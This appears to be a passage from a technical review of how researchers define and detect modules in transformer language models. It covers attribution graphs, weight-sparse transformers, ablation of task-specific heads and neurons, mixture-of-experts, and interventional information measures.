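Neurons made circuits more specific, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which use features instead. These features are the hidden units of transcoders, which are substitutes for MLP blocks, trained to produce the same output as the block from the same input. A transcoder has many hidden units, but only a few are active at a time, and ideally each responds to one recognisable thing.

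*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common version of the graph. It covers one prompt, and its nodes are the token embeddings, the features that are active at each layer and position, and the scores of possible next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, e_t^\top J\, d_s.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the vector it writes to the stream, and $e_t$ is the vector through which $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the signal travels from $s$ to $t$, with attention patterns and normalisation frozen at their values on this prompt. If the signal travels only along the skip connections and we leave out normalisation, $J$ is the identity, and the edge is a virtual weight multiplied by an activation.

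That multiplication removes many of the chance overlaps that clutter a graph of virtual weights, because a feature that is inactive on the prompt has no edges. Without the multiplication, the graph is much less useful. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights between features across all texts as "quite noisy", and says that this is why Anthropic's method needs a separate graph for each prompt.

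The transcoders do not reproduce the MLP blocks exactly, so the graph needs extra nodes for what they miss. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead, adds an error term to each transcoder's output, equal to the difference between that output and the real block's output on the prompt. The graph then matches the model's actual output, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph cannot explain whatever passes through them. The paper limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and computing one takes from a few seconds to a minute or two, depending on the model.

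There is little evidence so far that building circuits from features makes them consistent as well as specific. Li and Subramani repeated their test on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating its blocks. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This evidence comes from one model, and Li and Subramani call it preliminary.

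If every prompt has its own graph, the graphs must be combined before they can describe the whole model. One approach is to group similar graphs. Franco and colleagues traced one circuit per prompt and represented each circuit as a list of zeros and ones. The list recorded the circuit's nodes, its edges, or its edges together with the direction each signal uses. They found that the more detailed lists were crucial for grouping the circuits well. This approach produces families of similar prompts, each with a representative circuit, but it does not divide the model into parts.

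Another approach is to group nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". Researchers often do this by hand, but two recent methods reduce the labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) clusters features into supernodes that are easier for people to label. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses spectral clustering, the algorithm that Filan and colleagues applied to MLPs.

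They trace circuits of MLP neurons and give each neuron two profiles on each prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. For two neurons $i$ and $j$, let $p$ be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and $q$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The edge between the neurons is

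$$S_{ij} = \text{average of } \frac{2pq}{p+q} \text{ over the prompts whose circuits contain both.}$$

The fraction is high only if both similarities are high, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions end up apart.

This graph avoids several faults of the weight graph. Rotating the stream does not change either profile, and rescaling a neuron changes only the length of its input profile, which does not affect cosine similarity.

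The sign of a gated neuron, like those in Llama, is still arbitrary, because we can also rescale the neuron by a negative number. Under the published formulas, this reverses the neuron's input profile, so its similarity to a neuron with exactly the same role could fall from 1 to 0.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Earlier manual studies had found that models first recall the state and then its capital. The method divided the neurons into 64 clusters, a number the researchers chose themselves. Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster that the method had labelled as producing the first token of a capital made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a cluster for Dallas and Texas reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma"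 to 22.1%.

These effects match the two steps, so some of the clusters have distinct functions. But switching off most clusters one at a time had little effect on the answer. The boundaries between clusters are also blurred. The silhouette score, which compares how similar neurons are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The clusters are also not modules in the sense of the MLP studies. The edges between neurons measure similarity of role, as in the work of Lange and colleagues, instead of connection, so a neuron that detects "Dallas" might well be in a different cluster from the neuron it activates. Two neurons that never appear in the same circuit have an edge weight of zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts.

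Like other attribution graphs, these treat attention as fixed, which may leave out a lot. In the same study, the preceding eight tokens did not adequately explain when MLP neurons outside the first three layers became active. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time. Most neurons thus depend on signals that attention brings from some distance.

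### Transformers trained to be sparse

The remaining option is to change the model so that its weight graph is easier to read. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. Connected neurons tend to end up close together, and in small networks trained on simple tasks the modules can become visible to the eye.

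Gao and colleagues at OpenAI allow very few connections but do not penalise distances. They train transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also restrict activations so that about one in four is non-zero.

The nodes of their graph are neurons, the channels inside attention heads, and the points where blocks read from or write to a coordinate of the residual stream. Every non-zero weight is an edge. This is close to the MLP definition. Sparsity fixes the stream's axes, which the architecture leaves arbitrary, because rotating the stream would turn each non-zero weight into hundreds of small ones and violate the sparsity limit used in training. The same applies to the channels inside a head.

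The researchers find the circuit for a task by deleting nodes while keeping the model's error on the task low. They delete a node by fixing it at its average activation. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed performance.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head in a later layer has a constant query and uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

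Attention still depends on the text, but this graph shows which weights determine which positions the head attends to and which determine what it copies. But the edges alone do not describe the product of query and key, so an n-cut of this graph would treat a key and a value as if they contributed in the same way.

A small circuit is not necessarily separate from the rest of the model either. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses only nine. The other 32 lead to parts of the model that this task doesn't need, so the circuit itself would have a poor n-cut. This does not rule out larger modules, because almost any group of four nodes in a large network would have most of its edges leading outside.

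More complex tasks have less tidy circuits. One model predicts how many brackets close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text, then testing whether the average exceeds a threshold. The six channels that do this have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

Because the circuit takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model fail to account for a bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

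Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never come close to the efficiency of dense ones. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

For existing models, the paper proposes training a sparse model alongside the dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between their activations before each attention and MLP block. In a first test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Two successful edits don't establish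 that the graphs of the two models correspond in general.

Later work partly supports using single weights as edges in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, a much larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. It also notes that one weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each.

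Gao and colleagues looked for one circuit per task and did not divide the whole graph into clusters. They have released their models' weights, so other researchers could compute the n-cut of each model's graph and compare it with the n-cuts of shuffled copies. This comparison would matter even more than it did for pruned MLPs, because these models keep a much smaller share of their weights.

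## Modules defined by function in language models

To remove a model's ability to write code, an engineer only needs to find the parts that this ability needs and other abilities do not. This doesn't require a graph of how the whole model connects. Several groups have looked for modules this way since 2022. They don't have to decide which learned weights count as edges, so they avoid most of the problems that the residual stream and attention cause. But the parts they find may be less separate than the word "module" suggests.

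Suppose one group of neurons in a language model handles prose and another handles code. The code group might work alone, or it might take most of its input from the prose group. Either way, it is active only on code, and removing it reduces performance only on code. Removing the prose group reduces performance on code only if the code group depends on it. Activation patterns and removing only the code group can therefore show differential use, meaning that the model uses a part more for some tasks than for others, but they can't show that the parts interact weakly.

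### Parts that serve different topics

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* first tested whether different kinds of text use different parts of a model. The researchers ran their ten texts through OPT models and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If news and code used different parts of the model, two pieces of code should produce more similar vectors than a piece of code and a news article. The researchers found some trends but no strong evidence for or against modularity.

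Rotating the residual stream does not change cosine similarities, so this test avoids the problem of choosing axes. But a few extreme coordinates can dominate the result. Suppose every stream vector has a value of 50 in one coordinate and unrelated values with a standard deviation of 1 in the other 767. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.77, although only one coordinate matches. This may have happened to some extent in OPT-125M. When one of the researchers looked at single attention heads, the main difference between kinds of text usually came from one extreme coordinate, and single heads distinguished the texts no better than whole attention blocks did.

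Cosine similarity also ignores length. If a block adds almost nothing to the stream on two texts, its two tiny outputs can still point in different directions and look dissimilar. The researcher tried a version that divides every vector by the length of the longest one, but it also fails to treat tiny outputs as alike, because it gives any two tiny vectors a similarity near 0.

Lucius Bushnaq raised a more basic objection in a comment on the post. Comparing topics can at best find modules for different topics, but a network might also have modules for successive steps in processing the same text. For example, one part might identify which variables a program has defined, and another might select the next one to use. Both would be active on code and inactive on news, so the test would treat them as one part. Bushnaq added that a more direct way to find topic modules would be to record which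 heads and MLP blocks become unusually active on each topic, much as a brain scan compares responses to sights and sounds.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, do something close to this with single MLP neurons and without choosing the topics in advance. For each neuron and each text, they average the size of the neuron's activation over all tokens, and they normalise each neuron's values so that naturally active neurons don't dominate. The result is a table $A$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Their method, ULCMOD, divides the neurons into groups $U_1, \dots, U_K$ and the texts into groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$, and pairs them so as to maximise

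$$\mathcal{L} = \xi B, \qquad \xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module, and $B$ increases as the modules become closer in size. The algorithm starts from a rough clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module where it raises $\mathcal{L}$ the most. It then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes module.

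$B$ strongly favors modules of equal size. With two modules, dividing both the neurons and the texts 90 to 10 instead of evenly lowers $B$ by a factor of nearly 13, so the uneven division scores higher only if its average activation is nearly 13 times as high. Module sizes are therefore poor evidence of how much of the model each topic uses.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the largest, divided into ten modules ($K=10$), each module's neurons were clearly most active on that module's own texts. The modules also had recognisable topics. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one writing module at $K=10$ became separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing at $K=20$.

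To check that the modules carry information, the researchers used a simple classifier to predict a text's category from only the average activity of each module on that text. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75.4% of the time using ULCMOD's modules and 73.4% using those from the best of the five other clustering methods. The small difference suggests that any reasonable clustering can easily recover most of this topic information. ULCMOD also scores higher on $\mathcal{L}$, as expected, since the other methods do not try to maximise it.

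The score can't determine how many modules a model has. For the largest model, $\mathcal{L}$ falls from 64.6 million with five modules to 9.0 million with 20, mainly because smaller modules lower $B$. As with the n-cut, comparing raw scores would favour fewer modules regardless of how the model works.

Yu and colleagues call the modules "decoupled" and describe the low activation of neurons on other modules' texts as "minimal interactions". But this measures how neurons respond to texts, not how modules affect each other. Two modules could exchange signals on every text and still produce the same pattern, as long as each was most active on its own topic. The tests compare activations without removing any module, so they are evidence only that the modules are used to different degrees on different topics. Bushnaq's objection also applies, because neurons for successive steps in solving an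 equation would probably all end up in the mathematics module.

### Removing one capability and keeping another

Removing neurons is a stronger test, because a neuron can be active on a task without contributing to it. Pochinkov's 2023 experiments measured "separability", the extent to which different parts of a system are responsible for different tasks. The models came from Meta's OPT and Galactica families and ranged from 125 million to several billion parameters. The tasks were predicting the next token in general text, code, and Python code.

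For each MLP neuron, Pochinkov counted how often its activation was positive on code and how often on general text. The neuron's score is the ratio of the two frequencies. To remove the ability to code, Pochinkov deleted the neurons with the highest scores, measured the model's accuracy on both kinds of text, recalculated the scores and repeated the process. Recalculating matters because other parts of a model sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

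These measurements form a path on a graph with accuracy on general text along one axis and accuracy on code along the other. If we rescale both accuracies to start at 1 and let $a$ be twice the area under the path, then

$$\text{separability} = 100 \times |1-a|.$$

If both accuracies fall together, the path is a diagonal line, $a$ is 1, and separability is 0%. If code accuracy falls to zero before accuracy on general text changes, $a$ is 0 and separability is 100%. Suppose the first deletion leaves 90% of the accuracy on general text and 40% on code, and both then fall to zero along a straight line. The area under this path is 0.25, so separability is 50%.

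Separability is also 50% on a very different path, where both accuracies first fall together to 71% of their original values and code accuracy then drops to zero. The first model loses most of its coding accuracy with little loss on the other task, but the second may be useless for both tasks before code accuracy starts to fall separately. Pochinkov acknowledges that small changes in prediction performance can mean large changes in ability, and that the early part of the path is probably the most important.

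| Abilities compared | Separability in smaller models | Separability in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | 45–65% | 65–75% |
| Python and code in general | 0–20% | 20–35% |

The larger models are somewhat more separable, especially for Python. These figures are hard to compare with chance because Pochinkov plotted a random-deletion baseline but did not subtract its score. The sample of general text also contained some code, so perfect separation was impossible.

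Pochinkov also ran the test in reverse, deleting neurons for general text to keep only the ability to code. This reverse test distinguishes the two cases of the prose and code groups. Progress tended to stall, even in larger models. Pochinkov suggests this is because code contains English comments and so requires general language ability. If so, the code neurons are partly separate in use but depend on neurons that are also used for prose.

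Deleting MLP neurons generally separated the tasks better than deleting parts of attention heads. Pochinkov tentatively concluded that MLP neurons are more task-specific than attention heads. But the scores for attention heads used only the size of the activations just before each head's output matrix, and ignored how the query and key matrices determine where the head attends. A head might do something specific to code by attending to the right variable while producing activations of ordinary size.

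The coordinates inside a head are arbitrary, so Pochinkov also tried changing them by singular value decomposition before deletion. This did not help and may have made separation slightly worse. Pochinkov took the result as a hint that the original coordinates may be the right ones, partly because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Pochinkov states that over 87% of random pairs in 2,048 dimensions have a cosine similarity below 0.001 in absolute value, but the correct figure is about 4%. Near-orthogonality also does not favour one set of axes over another. A simpler explanation for the result is that singular value decomposition ranks directions by how strongly a matrix acts along them, which may be unrelated to the difference between prose and code.

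In 2024 Pochinkov and co-authors extended this work to the language model Mistral 7B and to vision transformers. They found that the pattern of which neurons matter for which task persists to some extent in models with random weights. Some neurons in such a model will respond more to code than to prose because the two kinds of text contain different tokens. Functional studies therefore need a comparison with untrained models, much as graph studies need a comparison with shuffled weights. Yu and colleagues' comparison of one clustering method with another does not meet this need.

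### A few heads that a capability needs

The best evidence that not all attention heads are general comes from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu et al., 2026), which looks for heads whose removal harms mathematics, code, swearing or rhyming without harming other abilities. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B individually takes 1,024 evaluations, and choosing five heads one after another takes 5,120. The paper's method needs between 100 and 200.

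It works by switching off many heads at once, in a different random combination each time, and measuring the model's accuracy on a task. Let $y$ be the list of $M$ measured accuracies. The table $\Phi$ has one row per measurement and one column per head, with a 1 if the head was off and a 0 if it was on. The method then estimates the effect $x_j$ of removing each head by solving

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\left\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1,$$

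where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with all heads on. The first term makes the estimated effects fit the measurements. The second penalises large effects and pushes most of them to exactly zero, which suits a task that depends on only a few heads. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers removed the top five heads for mathematics or code. GSM8K tests maths with word problems, and MBPP tests coding with short Python exercises. The general score averages four benchmarks of language understanding and knowledge.

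| Model | Heads in all | Maths heads off: GSM8K | Maths heads off: general | Code heads off: MBPP | Code heads off: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
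| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |

Removing a small fraction of the heads has a selective effect that question format alone does not fully explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads that Bair and colleagues found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, and that test uses multiple choice, as the general benchmarks do.

The paper also claims that larger models localise their abilities more strongly. The Llama results mostly fit this, but the Qwen results do not. Qwen 2.5 14B loses fewer points in mathematics than either of the smaller Qwen models, and the smallest loses the most in code. A drop in percentage points also depends on the model's initial accuracy.

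These heads are necessary but not sufficient for the task. In preliminary experiments, the models performed poorly when the researchers kept the task's heads and removed most of the others. Two heads in Llama 3.1 8B account for a drop of about 35 points on GSM8K. Earlier work found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second, so these two heads may deliver the numbers to parts of the model that do the calculation.

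Bair and colleagues call some of the other necessary parts universal heads. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the mathematics score by 81.3 points, the code score by 63.4 and the general score by 37.9. On one coding test, the damaged model answered every question with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. The researchers exclude universal heads from the lists of task-specific heads. This is reasonable if the goal is to disable one ability, but the lists then leave out shared parts that the ability also needs.

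This helps reconcile the result with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are barely specific to their tasks. Their circuits keep every component with a large effect, including those that all tasks share. A model can have a few specialised heads that depend on many shared components, and the two selection rules emphasise different parts of the model. This explanation is also consistent with Pochinkov's view that most attention heads are general.

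The statistical method also assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, and treats any interaction between them as noise. Suppose two heads can each do the same job, so removing one doesn't change the score but removing both lowers it by 40 points. If each measurement switches off a random 10% of heads, the equation without its penalty would give each head an effect of about −4 points. The penalty could reduce that to zero, in which case the method would miss both heads. The large drops after removal confirm that the heads the method finds matter, but it doesn't measure how strongly they interact with each other or with the rest of the model.

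The exact list of heads is less reliable than the drop in accuracy. With 100 measurements on GSM8K, the method found, on average, half of the top two heads identified by testing heads one by one, and a third of the top five. A single head may also be the wrong unit, because in all six models groups of heads share key and value matrices, and some of the heads for a task belong to the same group.

Testing a part of a model on only one benchmark can give the wrong idea of what that part does. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head could reduce accuracy on WMDP to near the 25% expected from guessing, but it did the same to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Bair and colleagues suggest that such heads help the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. Someone who tested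 only WMDP might conclude that the model had lost the dangerous knowledge, when it might still explain it in ordinary prose.

### Communities of weight matrices

Functional data can also supply the edges of a graph. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) build such a graph in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* and look for densely connected groups of nodes. Each node is a whole weight matrix, which they call a module even before any clustering. In the Llama models they study, each transformer block has four of these matrices in its attention block and three in its gated MLP block, so a model with 32 transformer blocks has 224 nodes.

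The researchers collected 174 multiple-choice datasets and asked ChatGPT 3.5 which cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, each question requires. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset, keeping the weights that seemed most important for its questions. Let $S_{ij}$ be the number of sampled questions in dataset $j$ that require skill $i$. Let $D_{jk}$ be the fraction of matrix $k$ that survives pruning for dataset $j$, reduced in proportion to the change in the model's accuracy. The importance of matrix $k$ for skill $i$, and the edge between matrices $k$ and $l$, are

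$$R_{ik} = \sum_j S_{ij}D_{jk}, \qquad P_{kl} = \sum_i R_{ik}R_{il}.$$

An edge therefore means that two matrices matter for the same skills, whether or not any signal passes between them. Its weight also depends on how important each matrix is overall. If two identical matrices have importances of 0.5 and 0.3 for two skills, the edge between them has a weight of 0.34. A third matrix with an importance of 0.9 for both skills has an edge of weight 0.72 to each of them, so both identical matrices are connected more strongly to the third than to each other. The Louvain method that the researchers use to find communities normally maximises $Q$, which partly corrects for this by accounting for each node's degree.

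Bhandari and colleagues applied the method to Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. In all three, the communities of matrices had significantly different mixtures of skills. They also built a similar graph of the skills, linking skills that rely on the same matrices. The communities in this graph did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Their agreement with those categories ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. ChatGPT assigned the skill labels, so it is unclear whether the mismatch reflects how the models work or how the skills were labeled.

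The researchers then trained the models further on the datasets linked to each community, updating either the matrices in that community, a random set of the same number of matrices, or all the matrices. The community's weights changed more than the random set's, but training the community gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. These results count against using the communities to decide which parts of a model to train. They do not rule out modules, because a model can learn to use many parts for a skill that originally depended on a few.

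Bhandari and colleagues write that matrices in one community "interact extensively" with other communities, but in their graph this means only that matrices in different communities are important for some of the same skills. They never change one community's output and measure how another responds, so their graph cannot show whether the communities are weakly connected in the sense of the MLP studies.

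### Experts found in a model and experts built into it

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Engineers use the design to save computation. Because it also looks modular by construction, researchers have searched for hidden experts in ordinary models.

In 2021 Zhengyan Zhang and co-authors introduced MoEfication, which divides the neurons of an existing MLP block into experts and adds a router. It groups neurons that have similar weights or tend to be active together. The converted model can skip most of a block's neurons for each token, which works only if the neurons needed for that token are concentrated in a few experts.

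In 2023 Zhang's group studied three functions of such neurons: responding to word meanings, storing facts and performing tasks. In models trained on large amounts of text, neurons were much more specialised than in models with random weights, and several groups each excelled at one function. Together with Pochinkov's later result, this suggests that training greatly strengthens a pattern already weakly present before training. The 2024 follow-up by Pochinkov and co-authors also compared MoEfication clusters with task-specific neurons, and found a closer match in the early and late layers than in the middle.

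Both of Zhang's studies cover only MLP blocks, as Pochinkov pointed out, and so leave out attention. Each group also lies within a single block, whose neurons have no direct connections to each other, so the groups are not densely connected parts of the network. Two groups that are rarely active together could both provide input to the same group in the next block.

Built-in experts have the same limitation. If each block has eight experts and the router selects two for each token, there are 28 possible pairs in each block and 784 combinations over two successive blocks. Whatever an expert adds to the residual stream is available to every expert in every later block, and all experts share the attention heads. The experts in one block are therefore separate only in the way that neurons in one layer are.

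Dividing a model into experts does not guarantee that each expert handles a different ability. Routers assign individual tokens to experts, and a token of code does not necessarily need an expert that is specific to code. An expert might specialise in punctuation and process text on every topic. Developers also commonly train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which saves computation, but the model may not use its abilities equally often.

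According to Bair and colleagues, research that includes several studies from 2025 has found that expert specialisation can improve performance and efficiency. They see a parallel with their task-specific heads. Better performance is evidence that specialisation is useful, but much weaker evidence that an expert is a module, because an expert could make a model more efficient by handling a frequent type of token that many abilities require.

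A more direct test would be to disable an expert, or a set of experts across blocks, and compare the damage with that from disabling random experts that process equally many tokens. Selective damage would show that the model uses those experts more for some functions than for others. Measuring interaction between experts would require a second experiment, because changing one expert's output changes the input to later routers, which may then select different experts. Researchers could hold the later routing fixed in one run and let it change in another, to separate the direct effect on later experts from the effect of selecting different ones.

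## What a definition for transformers would have to satisfy

Removing heads, neurons or experts can show which parts of a model a task depends on. The MLP definitions were more general and were meant to divide the whole network into parts that interact weakly. A definition that does this for transformers should at least find the correct modules in a network where we already know them.

We can build such a network by running two narrow transformers on the same text and adding their scores for the next token. If each has 12 blocks, a residual stream of 384 dimensions, and six heads and 1,536 MLP neurons per block, the combined network has the dimensions of OPT-125M. We leave out normalisation because it would link the halves slightly. Without it, they exchange no signals before the final addition. We then rotate the combined residual stream at random so that its coordinates no longer show the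 division.

### Tests that a candidate can fail

Rewriting a network without changing its internal computation should not change its score. If we undo the rotation of the two-part network, or rescale its ReLU neurons, the weights change but the same information passes between the same parts. Two networks with the same outputs should sometimes get different scores, though, because they can compute those outputs in different ways. One might add numbers by a general procedure while the other looks up every sum in a table, and these methods have different parts.

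The score must also handle texts of any length and connections that vary from text to text. If we switch off attention, the model processes each token independently, so the score should be about the same for texts of 512 and 2,048 tokens. A graph that gives every activation its own node fails this test because it would split into a separate part for each token.

Both modules of the two-part network run through all 12 blocks. A candidate definition has to distinguish this network from one in which each block splits the stream in two differently, so that signals from the two halves mix as they pass through the blocks. Scoring each weight matrix separately can't do this, as the earlier example of a stream with four coordinates shows.

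Any search for the best division of a network will find one that scores above average by chance, so the score needs a null model. An untrained transformer is an obvious choice, but it may not be neutral. *Selection Theorems*, co-written by Lucius Bushnaq, described two possible extremes in 2022. Signals might die out quickly in a random network, leaving distant parts nearly independent, so that the network looks modular before training. Or every part might influence every other, so that only training could create modules. Skip connections make the second more plausible for transformers, but someone would have to measure it.

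Low interaction should also predict that engineers can alter one part without disturbing another. To test this, researchers could take many divisions with different scores, alter one part in each, and check whether the damage to the other part grows with the predicted interaction. The alterations have to differ from any used to compute the scores, because otherwise the test would be circular.

Bushnaq and his co-authors added further constraints. Modularity has to be defined relative to a partition, because the separation between parts can't be measured until the parts are chosen. They would use the partition with the highest score, but the definition must not count a network as perfectly modular just because treating it as a single module leaves no communication between modules. The measure should also be hierarchical, so that it applies again inside each module, since modules can contain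 smaller modules as organs contain cells. It should follow the flow of information rather than the architecture, so a neuron that never activates should not affect it. They did not expect architectural measures to carry over from convolutional networks to transformers.

### Measuring information by intervention

The group's own proposal starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another:

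$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b,c)\,\log_2\frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)\,P(c)}.$$

Measuring information in bits has an advantage over counting the numbers that pass between neurons. If a neuron reacts only to whether its input is above zero, it receives at most 1 bit, however precise that input is. If the input is above zero nine times out of ten, it receives only 0.47 bits.

But mutual information measures how much information two parts share, whether or not one sends any to the other. If neurons $B$ and $C$ each copy an input $A$ that is a fair coin toss, they share 1 bit even if no connection runs between them. Correlations have the same problem.

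Subtracting the information that $B$ and $C$ both share with the input doesn't help, because every activation in the network is a function of the input. In the group's example, $A$ is the number 345,789. $B$ divides it by three and passes the result, 115,263, to $C$, which adds it to the original number. $C$ clearly uses what $B$ sends, but anyone who knows $A$ could work out $B$'s result, so the subtraction leaves 0 bits.

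Their solution is to force $B$ to take values that it would not normally take for a given input, and see how $C$ responds:

$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid \operatorname{do}(B=b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c \mid \operatorname{do}(B=b))}{P(c)}.$$

The term $\operatorname{do}(B=b)$ means that the researcher sets $B$ to $b$ regardless of the input. The values of $b$ occur as often as they do in normal runs, but no longer depend on $A$. In the coin example, forcing $B$ to 0 or 1 leaves $C$ at even odds, so the measure correctly gives 0 bits. If $C$ copies $B$ instead of $A$, the measure correctly gives 1 bit.

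However, the formula can miss the effect of a stream value on an attention score. Suppose the score is the product of two stream values, one from each of two tokens, and each value is independently 1 or −1 with equal chance. Whether we force the earlier token's value to 1 or to −1, the score is 1 on half the texts and −1 on the other half. The formula therefore gives 0 bits, even though reversing the earlier token's value always reverses the score. Calculating the information separately for each value of the later token and then averaging would give 1 bit, but the published formula doesn't include this step.

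The group suggested turning the measure into a modularity score by dividing the average information exchanged over all two-way partitions by the minimum over those partitions. This ratio is never below 1 and exceeds 1 in almost any random network, so it still needs a null model.

The group had no proof that its formula was right and had tried it only on a coin-toss thought experiment. It was least sure about which values to force on $B$. Values from unrelated texts may put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. The group also had not settled how to handle modules that span several layers and send information in both directions, and it was reconsidering whether modules should be groups of neurons or subspaces of the activations.

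The amount of computation is another obstacle. There are about $10^{11{,}097}$ ways to divide OPT-125M's 36,864 MLP neurons in two. The group proposed sampling partitions, searching with genetic algorithms, and using measures that need less computation for most of the search. But even one partition is hard to score, because the group sorts continuous activations into about ten ranges, which gives a module of just 100 neurons $10^{100}$ possible states. No dataset could be large enough to estimate the probabilities of those states, so a practical version would need a much simpler description of each module's output.

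### Changing the basis before drawing the graph

In a comment on the 2022 post about OPT models, Bushnaq suggested that the problem of cancelling signals might disappear if researchers described each layer in a basis where all features are orthogonal. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a more developed version of this idea in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They looked for a basis in which features in neighbouring layers interact as little as possible, then drew a graph of the remaining interactions.

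For each layer, the method finds the principal components of the activations over a dataset, drops directions that hardly vary, and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then works backwards from the output, computing the Jacobian, which measures how each direction in a layer affects the features of the next layer. The Jacobian's singular vectors become the new axes. The method drops directions that have no effect on the next layer, even if they vary a lot.

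Rotating the stream beforehand does not change the result, because the method chooses directions by how they vary and what they affect. The exception is when several directions have equally strong effects, in which case the method does not determine which axes to use within the space they span.

The strength of an edge comes from integrated gradients. If $F_i$ is a feature in the next layer and $f_j$ is the value of a feature in the current one, the effect of $f_j$ on a given text is

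$$A_{ij} = f_j \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z=\alpha f} d\alpha.$$

This method raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and adds up the changes in the output that come from $f_j$. If the output is the product of two inputs, 2 and 3, each input gets 3 of the total 6. The method can therefore give an attention score two ordinary edges, but the graph does not show that each input has no effect without the other.

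Each feature has one node for all tokens, so the graph's size doesn't depend on the length of the text. To calculate edge strengths, the researchers add up a feature's effects from all positions in the text for each later position, then take the root mean square over later positions and texts. Because the effects are added first, a feature that raises an output from one token and lowers it equally from another can end up without an edge to that output. To find modules, the researchers take logarithms of the edge strengths and search for the partition with the highest $Q$.

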